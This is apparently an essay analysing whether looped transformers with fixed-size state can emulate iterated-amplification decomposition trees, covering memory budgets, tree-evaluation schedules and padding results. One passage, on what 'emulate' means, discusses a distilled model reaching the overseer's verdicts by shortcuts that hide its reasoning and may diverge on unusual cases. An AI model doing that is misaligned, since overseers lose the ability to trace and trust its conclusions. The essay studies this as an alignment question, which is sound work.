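# Whether a looped model with a fixed-size hidden state can emulate a tree of subquestions

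## The decomposition tree and the looped model that would imitate it

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI assistant on questions too hard for any one person to answer or check. A person splits such a question into easier subquestions, copies of the assistant answer them, and the person combines the answers. The assistant then learns from the combined answer how to answer the original question directly.

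A looped transformer is a neural network that repeatedly applies the same block of layers to its own internal state before it outputs anything. It can spend many steps on one question without writing anything down, which makes it a candidate for the assistant's role. But it may not have enough memory, because repeatedly splitting a question can produce millions or billions of partial answers, and some looped models have only a fixed number of bits to store them.

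### Amplification and distillation

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the method for a human expert H and a learning assistant X. H receives a question Q and asks X a fixed number of subquestions, seeing each answer before asking the next. H then answers Q using all the subanswers. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for this team of one expert and several copies of X. It is an amplified system, meaning an assistant that answers a question by calling copies of itself on subquestions and combining their answers.

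One of their test tasks makes a convenient small example. The assistant gets a table for a function f, which takes two numbers from 1 to 8 and returns a number from 1 to 8, and a list of definitions. Suppose the list reads x := f(y, z), y := f(q, r), z := f(u, v), q := 3, r := 5, u := 2, v := 7, and the question is the value of x. H cannot read that off the list, so H asks for y and for z. Each of these splits again, into questions that the list answers outright. With f(3, 5) = 1, f(2, 7) = 6 and f(1, 6) = 4 in the table, the whole calculation looks like this:

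- x = f(y, z) = f(1, 6) = 4
  - y = f(q, r) = f(3, 5) = 1
    - q = 3
    - r = 5
  - z = f(u, v) = f(2, 7) = 6
    - u = 2
    - v = 7

This is a decomposition tree, with the original question at the root and the questions that need no further splitting at the bottom. The breadth b is the number of subquestions per question, the depth D is the number of levels of splitting below the root, and m is the number of bits in one answer. In the example, b = 2, D = 2 and m = 3, since three bits distinguish eight values. A full tree has bᴰ questions in its bottom row (here four) and (bᴰ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1) questions in total (here seven).

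Working through the tree takes one call per question, so the number of calls grows exponentially with depth. Distillation avoids this by training one model to give directly the answers that the amplified system gives after many calls. Christiano and colleagues run the amplified system on sampled questions and train X on the resulting pairs (Q, A) of question and final answer. To save the expert's time, they also train a second model, H′, to imitate how H picks subquestions and combines subanswers, and H′ then generates most of the training data.

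Each training example involves only one level of splitting, and depth builds up over the course of training. At first X answers at random, and H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X to answer questions one step harder, X learns those answers too, and the process repeats. The post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares this with DeepMind's Go program, which picks a move after 1,600 steps of tree search and trains its network to predict the move the search will choose. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the network is then trained to predict the stronger search's moves.

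In the 2018 experiments, a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the human, and X learned five toy tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. With all 64 definitions, the definitions task took about 6,000 queries to the algorithm, while ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of examples to learn tasks of this kind. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these results are not evidence about whether people can usefully split real questions. X was a fairly ordinary transformer rather than a looped model, with six layers to read the context and three to answer, which was enough for tasks of this size.

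### HCH, the tree without a limit

Christiano had earlier described an idealised version of the amplified system, which he named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), he imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. A commenter, Vaniver, explains that the process can still stop, because Hugh splits only the questions he can't answer himself. To prove a conjecture, Hugh might want lemmas A, B and C. The copy that receives A might want Aa, Ab and Ac, and the copy that receives Aa may simply see a proof.

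Vaniver adds that the copies could prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. Such a lemma is a shared subquestion, one whose answer is useful in more than one place. Strictly speaking, a structure with shared subquestions is not a tree. The task with the definitions also has shared subquestions, because several later variables may refer to the same earlier one.

In the discussion under the post, another commenter asked what HCH could do with ten levels in total, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each. Christiano guessed that it could do roughly what it takes to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people in the tree could pass pointers to one another. He said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. If the top question counts as the first level, then b = 10 and D = 9, and the tree contains about 1.1 billion questions,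 a billion of them in the bottom row.

A learning system can approximate HCH, although nobody can run HCH itself. For a prediction algorithm P, Christiano defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He notes that such a system cannot be more capable than P. So if P's architecture gives it too little memory for a certain kind of question, a better way of splitting questions during training will not add that memory.

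### The looped model

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, turns its input into vectors (lists of numbers) and sends them through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. In a looped transformer some or all of the layers form a shared block, and the model runs that block repeatedly. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) notes the practical consequence, that the depth of the computation no longer depends on the number of parameters. The rule for one iteration is short:

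new state = block(old state, input)

or, with Sₜ for the state after t iterations, Sₜ₊₁ = B(Sₜ, input). The model repeats this T times and decodes its answer from the last state. The weights inside B stay the same throughout, and so does the input. Only the state changes, and M is its size in bits. Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, counts M as the number of vectors in the state, times the length of each vector, times the bits per number. Where the number of vectors is fixed whatever the length of the input, the model is a compressed loop. Other looped models carry one vector for every position of the input, so that their state grows with it.

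A looped model is appealing here because it can take more sequential steps by running longer, and deeper trees need more of them. The model can't combine y and z before it has them, so working up a tree of depth D takes at least D sequential steps. A single pass through an ordinary transformer provides a fixed number of these steps, one per layer, however long the question is. Zhang cites the formal version of this limit by Merrill and Sabharwal, who show that under standard assumptions about numerical precision, one pass can compute only what a family of constant-depth circuits can compute.

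Looping also helps trained models. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) tested small transformers on synthetic school-maths problems. Each problem was a graph of sums modulo 7, up to four levels deep, which is close to a decomposition tree with shared subquestions. A single layer run once got 24.5 per cent right, where guessing gives about 14. The same layer run eight times got 73.2 per cent, and so did a model with eight separate layers and eight times the parameters. On these problems the model needed depth, and reusing weights worked as well as adding new ones.

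At a larger scale, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers before the loop, four shared layers inside it, and two after it, so 32 iterations amount to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. On a set of hard science questions, the finished model scored 24 per cent with one iteration, no better than chance, and 38 per cent with 32. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of looping, because training had prepared the model to run for more than one iteration. An early checkpoint scored 29 per cent on those questions, only slightly above the 27 per cent scored by a non-looped model with the same number of parameters and the same training data. On school-maths problems with written working, the checkpoint scored 9 per cent and the non-looped model 2 per cent.

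Both teams used loops that keep a vector for every input position. Their results are good evidence that iterations can substitute for layers, but they don't show how well a loop with a compressed state would perform.

### Two meanings of "emulate"

A looped model emulates the amplified system in a weak sense if it gives the same root answer, and in a strong sense if it also works out the same intermediate answers on the way. In the example, a model that emulates the system in the strong sense has the values y = 1 and z = 6 somewhere in its state before it reaches x = 4.

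Distillation requires the model only to match the tree's root answer. Each training pair contains a question and its final answer, and Christiano and colleagues say the model may solve the task "in a totally different way". They consider this a strength, since solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than looking at the whole.

A model might reach the root answer in a different way. Suppose the table gives f(a, 6) = 4 for every a. Then if z is 6, x must be 4, and the model can skip the whole branch under y. In another of the five toy tasks, X must apply a permutation k times to a starting element. The hand-coded decomposition halves k, so it applies the permutation 37 times by applying it 18 times, then 18 more, then once. But if the starting element lies on a cycle of length 5, 37 applications end at the same element as two. A model that detects the cycle gets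 the root answer without computing the intermediate ones.

An overseer who wants the fast distilled model to be as good as the slow system has reason to care which one she gets. With the slow system, she can read the record of subquestions and subanswers to see where a conclusion came from. She can still ask the distilled model about y separately, because the training questions have to cover the subquestions too, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model used that value when it worked out x.

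The difference matters more when splitting a question involves value judgements. One example in the 2018 paper compares two designs for a city's public transport by usefulness, cost and risk, then splits these into routes, groups of passengers, and construction and maintenance costs. Part of answering the question is deciding how much weight to give each consideration. A model that reaches the usual verdicts by some shortcut could match the slow system on the training questions but give different answers about an unusual design, where nobody has run the slow system to compare. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, lists as one condition for success that distillation produces a much faster agent without "losing important aspects of what H values". It also explains that the scheme uses a fast model because Christiano wants the result to need no more computation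 to run than a system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Some shortfall is normal. In the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues found that X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. X lags because its target keeps changing during training, and more training can narrow the gap. But more training would not help if the model had no room for the answers the task requires, and the overseer would need to know that before relying on the fast model for larger trees.

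### The argument that state size is the limit

The case for expecting such a shortage rests on five premises.

1. **The loop carries forward only a state of fixed size.** Whatever the model has worked out by the end of one iteration must fit into M bits if the next iteration is to use it. The weights and the input do not change, so they cannot hold a new partial answer.
2. **A broad, deep tree obliges the model to hold many answers at once.** While it works on one branch it must keep the results of others, at m bits each, and the number of these grows with b and D. The proofs in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) include a recurrent network that evaluates a tree in just this manner, with a stack of pending results in its hidden state.
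3. **The model must store an answer that it will need later.** It cannot throw the answer away and work it out again when the time comes.
4. **More iterations cannot replace missing state.** A larger T gives the model more computation and leaves M where it was. Zhang argues this for compressed loops in particular.
5. **A vector of given width holds only so many usable answers.** Width here means the length of the vector. Multiplying it by the bits per number gives a nominal capacity, but the block also has to find each answer again and read it without mixing it up with the rest.

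If all five hold, then for any compressed loop there is a tree size beyond which its state is too small to emulate the amplified system, however long it runs.

Rough figures show why this looks plausible. Each vector in the model by Geiping and colleagues has 5,280 numbers, which at 16 bits each gives it a nominal capacity of 84,480 bits. If an answer is a sentence of 125 characters, or about 1,000 bits, the vector can hold at most 84 answers. The bottom row of the tree in Christiano's guess about general relativity has a billion answers, or about a trillion bits. The comparison is crude because it assumes that the model has to hold the entire bottom row at once, and whether it does depends on the order in which it goes through the tree.

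The premises are also not equally strong for both meanings of "emulate". Premises 2 and 3 concern the tree's intermediate answers, so they apply most directly to a model that computes those answers. If the model only has to match the root answer, the argument must also show that no other way of reaching that answer needs less memory. The cycle in the permutation is a counterexample, because its root answer can be reached with less memory another way.

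## What counts as the recurrent state

Premise 1 is that a looped model carries forward only a state of fixed size. This is true of every looped transformer while it works on a single question, because the number of vectors in its state stays the same across iterations. But the size can differ between questions. The best-known looped models carry one vector for each input token (a word or part of a word), so a question twice as long gives them twice the state.

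### Three memory budgets

In a June 2026 preprint, Zhang defines three kinds of model by what each can retain between steps. The count M excludes the weights, the input, and any workspace that the model fills and discards within a step.

A compressed loop has s vectors, which Zhang calls slots, each with d numbers of p bits:

M = s · d · p

In every iteration, the slots take in information from the input through attention, the operation by which one vector in a transformer collects information from others. The slots can also attend to each other. The model stores no intermediate results alongside the input. With 8 slots of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each, M is 262,144 bits regardless of the question's length.

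A sequence-state loop has a vector at each of the n input positions:

M = n · d · p

All n vectors can change in every iteration. At the same width and precision, the model has 327,680 bits of state for a question of ten tokens and about 328 million for a question of ten thousand tokens.

The remaining memory budget M is for a model that writes out its intermediate steps. This model's scratchpad is the tokens it has written so far, which it can reread. After it has written ℓ tokens from a vocabulary of size V, M is about ℓ · log₂ V bits.

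A scratchpad stores very little information per token. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, each written token holds 15.6 bits, so a thousand tokens hold 15,600 bits, less than half the nominal capacity of one vector in the examples above. The scratchpad's advantage is that it grows as long as the model keeps writing, whereas the number of vectors in either kind of loop stays fixed.

### The state in real models

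The recurrent-depth model by Geiping and colleagues carries a row of 5,280 numbers for every token. The rows start as random noise, and the loop receives the embedded input again at each iteration, so the state does not have to preserve the question. During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of iterations at random for each sequence, usually a moderate number and occasionally a much larger one.

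*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a family of looped language models with 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters. The loop contains 24 layers in the smaller model and 48 in the larger, and each vector has 2,048 numbers. Training began with 8 iterations, but the loss kept spiking, so the team cut the number to 4. Ouro receives its input only once, before the first iteration, so its state must also retain any information from the question that the model still needs. Nominally, this takes little of the state's capacity, since 15.6 of a vector's 32,768 bits are enough to identify a token.

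*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model for puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. The model has only two layers and carries two vectors per position, one for its current solution and one for its reasoning. In each cycle, it updates the reasoning six times and then the solution once. It runs three cycles and repeats all three up to 16 times, for a maximum of 336 passes through the network.

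The table gives the nominal size of each state at 16 bits per number.

| Model | Numbers per position | Layers in the loop | Iterations in training | Bits per position | Bits for 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent-depth model | 5,280 | 4 | random | 84,480 | 84.5 million |
| Ouro | 2,048 | 24 or 48 | 8, later 4 | 32,768 | 32.8 million |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 2 × 512 | 2 | up to 336 | 16,384 | 16.4 million |

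All three are sequence-state loops. Zhang suggests that many practical looped language models lie between the compressed and the sequence-state budget, but two of these carry the full n · d · p, and the third, the Tiny Recursive Model, carries twice that.

The figures are upper limits. The Tiny Recursive Model, for instance, rescales each position's vector to a standard length after every update, as *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) describes, so the length can't store anything. The state can also be far larger than the task needs. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) gives the Sudoku version a width of 512 and 16 positions besides the 81 cells, which makes a state of about 1.6 million bits. A completed Sudoku grid takes fewer than 260 bits to write down.

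Glass and colleagues also removed one of the two vectors per position, which halves the state. When Jolicoeur-Martineau tried this earlier, accuracy on hard Sudokus fell from 87.4 to 71.9 per cent. In similar runs, Glass and colleagues found that a plain single-state model solved over 99 per cent of its training puzzles but little more than half of the test puzzles. The model failed to generalise rather than running out of capacity, which would have hurt its results on the training puzzles too. Their own single-state design, which updates some parts of each vector more slowly than others, scored 3.8 points higher than the two-state model.

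Looping a transformer produces one vector per position by default. A transformer layer takes in n vectors and outputs n vectors of the same width, so its output can be fed back in as input. Ordinary training also needs all n vectors, because it scores the model's next-token prediction at every position. To compress the recurrent state, a designer has to add a component that squeezes the input into a few slots.

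A looped transformer's recurrent state contains a vector for every token position. The phrase "hidden state" obscures this because in an older kind of network, the recurrent neural network, it means a single summary of everything read so far, which the network updates as each new token arrives. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) distinguishes that kind of recurrence, which runs along the sequence, from the looped transformer's, which runs through depth. A looped transformer processes all the tokens, then processes them all again. When Zhu and colleagues write of the hidden state after t loops, they mean the vector at one position i, so a model reading a 1,000-token prompt has a thousand hidden states. In the recurrent-depth model, one vector has nominal room for 84 answers, so the whole state for that prompt has nominal room for about 84,000.

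The recurrent-depth model and Ouro both use causal attention, so each position can read only itself and earlier positions. If a long document comes before the question, the vectors over the document can hold facts about the document but nothing that depends on the question. Partial answers to the question have to go into the vectors from the question onwards, so they can use only part of the recurrent state.

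The cache can make a looped model's recurrent state look larger than it is. A transformer's cache stores what its attention layers computed for earlier tokens. *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard looped model stores this for every layer at every iteration, so the cache grows with the number of iterations. For the smaller Ouro model with four iterations, it would be 192 times the size of the recurrent state. But while the model processes a prompt, each iteration computes these entries anew from the current vectors, so the cache passes nothing extra to the next iteration. The cache becomes useful when the model starts writing, because the model can then reuse the stored results for earlier tokens as it processes each new one.

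Yang and colleagues use a different design, in which later iterations also read a frozen cache from the first. This cache does not grow with the number of iterations, but it still grows with the length of the input. Zhang makes the same point about cache-sharing in general, which makes memory independent of the number of iterations without making the state small relative to the input.

### Padding

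Padding the input with blank tokens gives a sequence-state loop a larger state without lengthening the question. The blanks contain no information, but each has a vector that the loop can update, so they count towards n in Zhang's accounting. At Ouro's width, a thousand blanks add 32.8 million bits. The blanks are all present from the start, so the model can work on them in parallel, whereas it writes scratchpad tokens one after another.

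*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows how a transformer can use this space. Suppose the question is whether every position i in a text of n positions has some matching position j. The model gets n² blanks, one for each pair (i, j). In one layer, the vector at each blank records whether its pair matches. The next layer combines the results from all blanks with the same i to determine whether that i has a match, and a third layer checks whether every i has one. A statement with k variables needs nᵏ blanks, and each level of nesting takes one more layer.

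Padding also gets around the limits of causal attention, because blank positions come after the input and can read all of it. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a causal transformer can reproduce one without a causal mask if it has n blanks for each layer, where n is the prompt length. For a 1,000-token prompt and 132 layers, that is 132,000 blanks.

Their main theorem combines padding with looping. The number of blanks can be any polynomial in n, so it grows no faster than some fixed power such as n² or n³. If the number of iterations grows as (log n)ᵈ, for a fixed whole number d ≥ 1 (here an exponent, not the width), the model can solve exactly the problems in the class TCᵈ. These are the problems that circuits can solve with polynomially many gates and a depth that grows as (log n)ᵈ, where a gate may take a majority vote over its inputs. Without looping, the same padding reaches only TC⁰,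 the class for constant-depth circuits.

A padded model can evaluate a Boolean formula, such as (a and b) or (c and not d), with about log n iterations. The formula is a decomposition tree whose subquestions are the parts in brackets, each with a one-bit answer. The input contains the whole tree.

A follow-up paper, *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), examines which features of the model this result depends on. It defines a transformer's volume as its width times its precision, which gives the number of bits at each position. Once volume grows at least as fast as log n, roughly the number of bits needed to give every position its own number, extra width adds nothing to what a padded model can compute. More iterations still help, as does letting precision grow with log n instead of keeping it constant, but faster growth in precision brings no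 further benefit.

For 1,000 positions, log₂ n is about 10 bits, and an Ouro vector has 32,768 bits. On this analysis, a model that needs room for more answers can use more positions instead of wider vectors. However, the theorems describe how power grows as inputs get longer, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They also allow a very large number of blanks, since n² is already a million for a 1,000-token prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal say that practical attempts at padding have had mixed results so far.

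### Trees in the prompt and trees that grow from it

Whether a vector per token is enough depends on where the tree comes from. If the prompt spells out the whole tree, the state grows with the tree. But if the prompt contains only the root question and the model generates the subquestions as it works, the tree can be exponentially larger than the prompt.

The task with the definitions, in which a variable may be a function f of two others, is of the spelled-out kind. Take a full binary tree with nine levels of splitting below the root. It has 1,023 variables. The list gives the values of 512 directly and defines the other 511 through f. If a definition such as "x := f(y, z);" takes 9 tokens and "q := 3;" takes 4, the list is 6,647 tokens long. Over that many tokens, a model of Ouro's width has a state of about 218 million bits. The values of all 1,023 variables take up 3,069 bits, at three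 bits each.

The model can keep each value in the vector at the end of that variable's definition, provided the list puts every variable after the ones it depends on. The first iteration fills in the 512 given values, the second works out the 256 variables directly above them, and the tenth reaches the root. Adding a level would double the number of variables and roughly double the length of the list, so the room per answer would stay about the same. In general, if each of N questions takes up at least one token, the state has at least N · d · p bits and the answers take up N · m bits. The answers nominally fit whenever a single answer fits into a single vector, which at Ouro's width allows about 4,000 characters per answer.

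With trees of this kind, the model is more likely to run short of iterations. Suppose the 1,023 definitions form a chain, each variable depending on the one before it and a known number. Computing the variables in order requires holding only one value at a time but takes about a thousand sequential steps. With spare room, the model can take fewer. Because one argument of each step is known, the step can be stored as a table that maps each of eight possible values to a result, which takes 24 bits. The model can merge the tables of neighbouring vectors in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, reaching the end of the chain in about ten rounds.

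A game is an example of the other kind. Two players take turns setting 40 switches on or off, and a rule of about 1,000 tokens determines who has won once all are set. The question is whether the first player can force a win. It splits into two copies of the same question, one with the first switch on and one with it off, and so on through all 40 switches. So b = 2, D = 40, and every answer is a single bit. The bottom row has 2⁴⁰ questions, about 1.1 trillion, none of which appear in the prompt.

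Ouro's state for 1,000 tokens has 32.8 million bits, and the bottom row alone needs more than 33,000 times that many. About 34 million blanks of padding could make up the difference if the model used every bit of every vector. But if the game has 80 switches and the rule doubles in length to 2,000 tokens, the state doubles while the bottom row becomes about a trillion times longer. Holding that row would take about 37 billion billion blanks, and even n³ allows only 8 billion. For any fixed power of n, a large enough game needs more blanks than that power allows.

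Many of the questions for which Christiano proposed amplification are of this second kind. Someone who asks for a proof supplies the conjecture but not the lemmas. Some questions are mixed. If the question is whether a long contract contains any unfair terms, the first subquestions might each cover one clause, and the state has vectors for every clause. But judging a clause may raise questions about precedent, or about what the parties could reasonably have expected, and the contract contains no tokens for those.

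When the prompt contains the tree, premise 1 doesn't hold for all looped models, because a sequence-state loop keeps a vector per token and its state therefore grows with the tree. A weaker form of the premise still holds when a short question generates the tree. A vector per token is much more state than a few slots, but both are small compared with a tree that doubles in size with every level.

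Even so, a state can be large enough to emulate a tree much larger than itself. In the permutation task, if the number of applications k is a trillion, writing k in the prompt takes only 13 digits, and halving k at each level gives a tree of about 40 levels with a trillion single applications at the bottom. A model that carries these out in order only has to hold the current element and a 40-bit count of the applications remaining.

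## How many answers must be held at once

Premise 2 is that a broad, deep tree requires the model to hold many answers at once. The permutation task doesn't require this because each step needs only the result of the step before. In most trees, though, a question needs answers from several branches, so the model must store the answers from one branch while it works on another. How many it must store depends on the order of work.

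An example tree has three subquestions per question (b = 3), six levels of splitting (D = 6) and answers of 200 bits (m = 200), or about 25 characters. Its rows contain 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 and 729 questions, for a total of 1,093. We assume for now that the input lists every question, so the state only has to hold answers, and that the model can discard an answer once it has used it.

### Level by level and depth first

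In a level-by-level schedule, the model answers one whole row of questions per iteration, starting from the bottom. The first iteration answers all 729 questions in the bottom row. The second combines these answers in threes to answer the 243 questions above, and the seventh answers the root question. The state is fullest after the first iteration, when it holds 729 answers, or 145,800 bits.

In a depth-first schedule, the model finishes one branch before starting the next and keeps only the answers it still needs. At one question per iteration, this takes about 1,093 iterations. The state is fullest when the model has just answered the last question in the bottom row. It then holds the answers to two sibling questions at each of the six levels, plus the answer it just produced, for a total of 2 × 6 + 1 = 13 answers, or 2,600 bits. For any full tree, the maximum is (b − 1) · D + 1 answers.

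Doubling the depth to D = 12 gives a tree of 797,161 questions. Working level by level, the model needs 13 iterations and must hold 531,441 answers, or about 106 million bits. Working depth first, it needs about 797,161 iterations but holds at most 25 answers, or 5,000 bits. Doubling the depth therefore squares the number of answers held at once if the model works level by level, but less than doubles it if the model works depth first.

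Premise 2 is therefore false as it stands. The number of answers a model must hold grows exponentially with depth only if the model has to finish in few iterations. With enough time, it needs room for just b − 1 more answers for each additional level. In Christiano's general relativity tree, with b = 10 and D = 9, a depth-first model never holds more than 82 answers. At 1,000 bits each, they would nominally fit into one vector of the recurrent-depth model, but working through the tree this way would take about 1.1 billion iterations.

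### Room for the questions

An amplified system starts with only the root question, so a model that emulates it has to keep track of questions as well as answers. In the depth-first schedule, when the model reaches the last question in the bottom row, the five questions on the path between it and the root are still unanswered. If a question also takes 200 bits, the state needs room for 18 items, or 3,600 bits. In general, it needs room for b · D items, one for each subquestion at each level of the current path. For the general relativity tree, that is 90 items, slightly more than one vector can nominally hold.

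The level-by-level schedule is affected more. The model first has to split questions from the top down, which takes six more iterations. It also has to keep the 363 questions between the root and the bottom row, because combining the answers to a question's subquestions requires the question itself. The state holds at most 1,092 items, or 218,400 bits.

Sometimes the model can't work level by level. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, the expert sees each answer before asking the next subquestion. If the second subquestion actually depends on the first answer, the model must finish the first branch before it begins the second. When this is true throughout the tree, the model has to work depth first. The state can then be small, but the model needs at least one sequential step for every question.

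### Orders in between

If the subquestions are known in advance, the model can mix the two schedules, for example by doing the bottom four levels of splitting in parallel and the top two depth first. The tree has nine branches that start two levels below the root, each with 81 questions in its bottom row. The model takes five iterations per branch and four more to answer the root and the three questions under it, for a total of 49. While it works on the last branch, it holds up to 81 answers from that branch and four from branches it has finished, so it needs room for 85.

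If k is the number of levels of splitting that the model does in parallel, the formulas are:

iterations = bᴰ⁻ᵏ · (k + 1) + (bᴰ⁻ᵏ − 1)/(b − 1)

answers held = bᵏ + (b − 1) · (D − k)

For the tree with b = 3 and D = 6, they give the following.

| Levels done in parallel (k) | Iterations | Answers held | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (level by level) | 7 | 729 | 145,800 |
| 5 | 19 | 245 | 49,000 |
| 4 | 49 | 85 | 17,000 |
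| 3 | 121 | 33 | 6,600 |
| 2 | 283 | 17 | 3,400 |
| 1 | 607 | 13 | 2,600 |
| 0 (depth first) | 1,093 | 13 | 2,600 |

At the top of the table, going from 7 iterations to 19 cuts the number of answers the model must hold at once by two thirds. At the bottom, answering three sibling questions together takes no more room than answering them one by one, since all three answers have to be in the state before the model can combine them. A model with room for 13 answers can therefore use 607 iterations instead of 1,093.

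Existing models could, at least nominally, run some of these schedules. The recurrent-depth model's 32 iterations are enough for the schedule with 19, whose 49,000 bits would fit into one of the model's vectors. The Tiny Recursive Model's 336 passes are enough for the schedule that holds 17 answers.

The table assumes that one iteration can handle a whole row, however long. This is plausible for a sequence-state loop with a vector for every question, because the block works on all vectors at once. It is much less plausible for a compressed loop. With eight slots that could each handle one question per iteration, the bottom row alone would take 92 iterations. However, a block with many layers, such as Ouro's, may handle several levels in one iteration.

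### Solving a whole level at once

*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, by Gilad Yehudai, Noah Amsel and Joan Bruna, proves that a transformer can carry out the level-by-level schedule. The paper is about compositional reasoning questions. Such a question is a tree in which every node v carries a vector xᵥ, with entries from a small fixed set. A leaf, meaning a node with nothing below it, has its own vector as its answer. Every other node takes over one of its children's answers, the one that best matches its own vector:

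A(v) = the answer A(u), among the children u of v, for which ⟨A(u), xᵥ⟩ is largest

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

True-or-false formulas are a special case, in which (1, 0) stands for true and (0, 1) for false. A node with the vector (1, 0) selects a true child if it has one, so it works as an "or". A node with the vector (0, 1) selects a false child if it has one, so it works as an "and". Negation takes a slightly larger arrangement of nodes. In an appendix, nodes can also apply other operations from a fixed list, such as addition modulo a prime. These rules are much simpler than a person's judgement about how to combine several answers, but the calculation has the same structure.

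The transformer in the proof has one token per node and roughly one layer per level. Each token's vector contains the node's own vector, a code that identifies the node, its parent's code, and the node's depth in the tree. The codes are strings of +1s and −1s, about 4 log n of them for a tree of n nodes, and no two codes match closely. The transformer can therefore find a node's children by matching the node's code to the parent codes in other tokens.

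In each layer, each node just above the current bottom row attends to its best-matching child and copies that child's answer. The layer then rewrites these nodes as leaves, so the row above can do the same in the next layer. Because every layer has the same weights, a looped model can run the construction by repeating a single layer once per level.

The number of layers has to grow with the tree. Yehudai and colleagues show that no fixed number is enough for all compositional reasoning questions, assuming that evaluating true-or-false formulas lies outside the constant-depth class TC⁰. Complexity theorists generally believe this assumption but have not proved it.

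The construction saves time but uses a lot of memory, because it is a sequence-state loop with a vector for every node. It also needs the input to include codes that describe the shape of the tree.

### A loop that learned to remove one level per iteration

The theorem does not establish whether training finds suitable weights. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer, with only 280 learned parameters, that works level by level on true-or-false expressions. One such expression is ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (∼0)), where 1 means true, 0 means false, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ∼ means "not". Each iteration has five steps.

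1. The model finds the deepest brackets. It counts +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, and keeps running totals from both ends of the expression. The totals are highest inside the deepest brackets.
2. It separates these places into clusters, here (1 ∨ 0) and (∼0).
3. Attention operates within each cluster. At the position of the operator (∨, ∧ or ∼), it adds up the vectors of the operator and the values it applies to. The sum records which symbols are present, without their order.
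4. A small network looks up the result. With true and false as the only values, it has to know just eight cases.
5. The model writes the result at the operator's position, blanks out the rest of the cluster and leaves everything outside the clusters as it was.

The example becomes (1 ∧ 1) after one iteration and 1 after two. The model stops when no brackets remain, so the number of iterations equals the depth of the expression.

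This model can't run out of room, because each answer replaces its own operator in the input. Each position holds one of seven symbols or a blank, which takes three bits. The depth-30 expressions in the tests had 2,748 tokens on average, so the state for an expression of that length takes about 8,200 bits. The information in the state shrinks with every iteration, as clusters turn into single values and blanks.

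Ito and colleagues first set the weights by hand and proved that the model evaluates every such expression correctly. They then trained the model from random weights on expressions of depth 1 and 2, scoring only its final state. The model had to learn from these expressions which symbols raise and lower the bracket count, which symbols should attend to which, and the table of results. Nine of ten runs found an exact solution. These models made no mistakes on 100 expressions at each depth from 3 to 30, the longest of which had 7,441 tokens.

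Slightly larger versions, with 924 and 4,416 parameters, learned arithmetic modulo 10 and ListOps, respectively. ListOps is a benchmark of nested operations on lists of digits, such as taking the maximum or the median. All ten arithmetic runs and nine of the ten ListOps runs succeeded. The longest ListOps problem had more than 41,000 tokens.

Ito and colleagues gave the model a lot of help by building in the running totals, the division into clusters and the rule for stopping. The model also rounds its symbols to exact zeros and ones in every iteration, so small errors can't accumulate. It needs complete brackets, operations that ignore the order of their inputs, and at most three inputs per operation. Without the brackets, it would have to work out the tree itself, as a model given only the root question must do.

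Standard looped transformers did far worse with the same training. On true-or-false expressions, models that had learned depths 1 and 2 got 50 to 61 per cent right at depth 3, against 50 for guessing. In arithmetic they got 10 to 23 per cent, against 10 for guessing. These models had a vector for every token, and Ito and colleagues gave them the right number of iterations, so they had enough room and time, but they had not learned a step they could repeat on deeper expressions. The arithmetic result is weaker evidence, because only one run in five had mastered the training depths with each way of encoding positions.

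### Memory rank

Yehudai and colleagues consider a recurrent neural network that reads the nodes of the tree one by one in depth-first order. Children come before their parent, just as (2 + 3) × 6 becomes 2 3 + 6 × in reverse Polish notation. The network's hidden state acts as a stack, a list in which it adds and removes items only at the top. The network puts each leaf's value on the stack. When it reads a parent, it takes the top two answers off, combines them and puts the result back.

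How tall the stack gets depends on which child comes first. Yehudai and colleagues capture the best case with a number called the memory rank. In a binary tree, a leaf has rank 0, and every other node v has

rank(v) = max(higher child's rank, lower child's rank + 1)

The "+ 1" is for the answer that has to wait while the network works on the second child. Here is a small tree with six leaves, two under each of C, E and B:

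- root: max(2, 1 + 1) = 2
  - A: max(1, 1 + 1) = 2
    - C: max(0, 0 + 1) = 1
    - E: max(0, 0 + 1) = 1
  - B: max(0, 0 + 1) = 1

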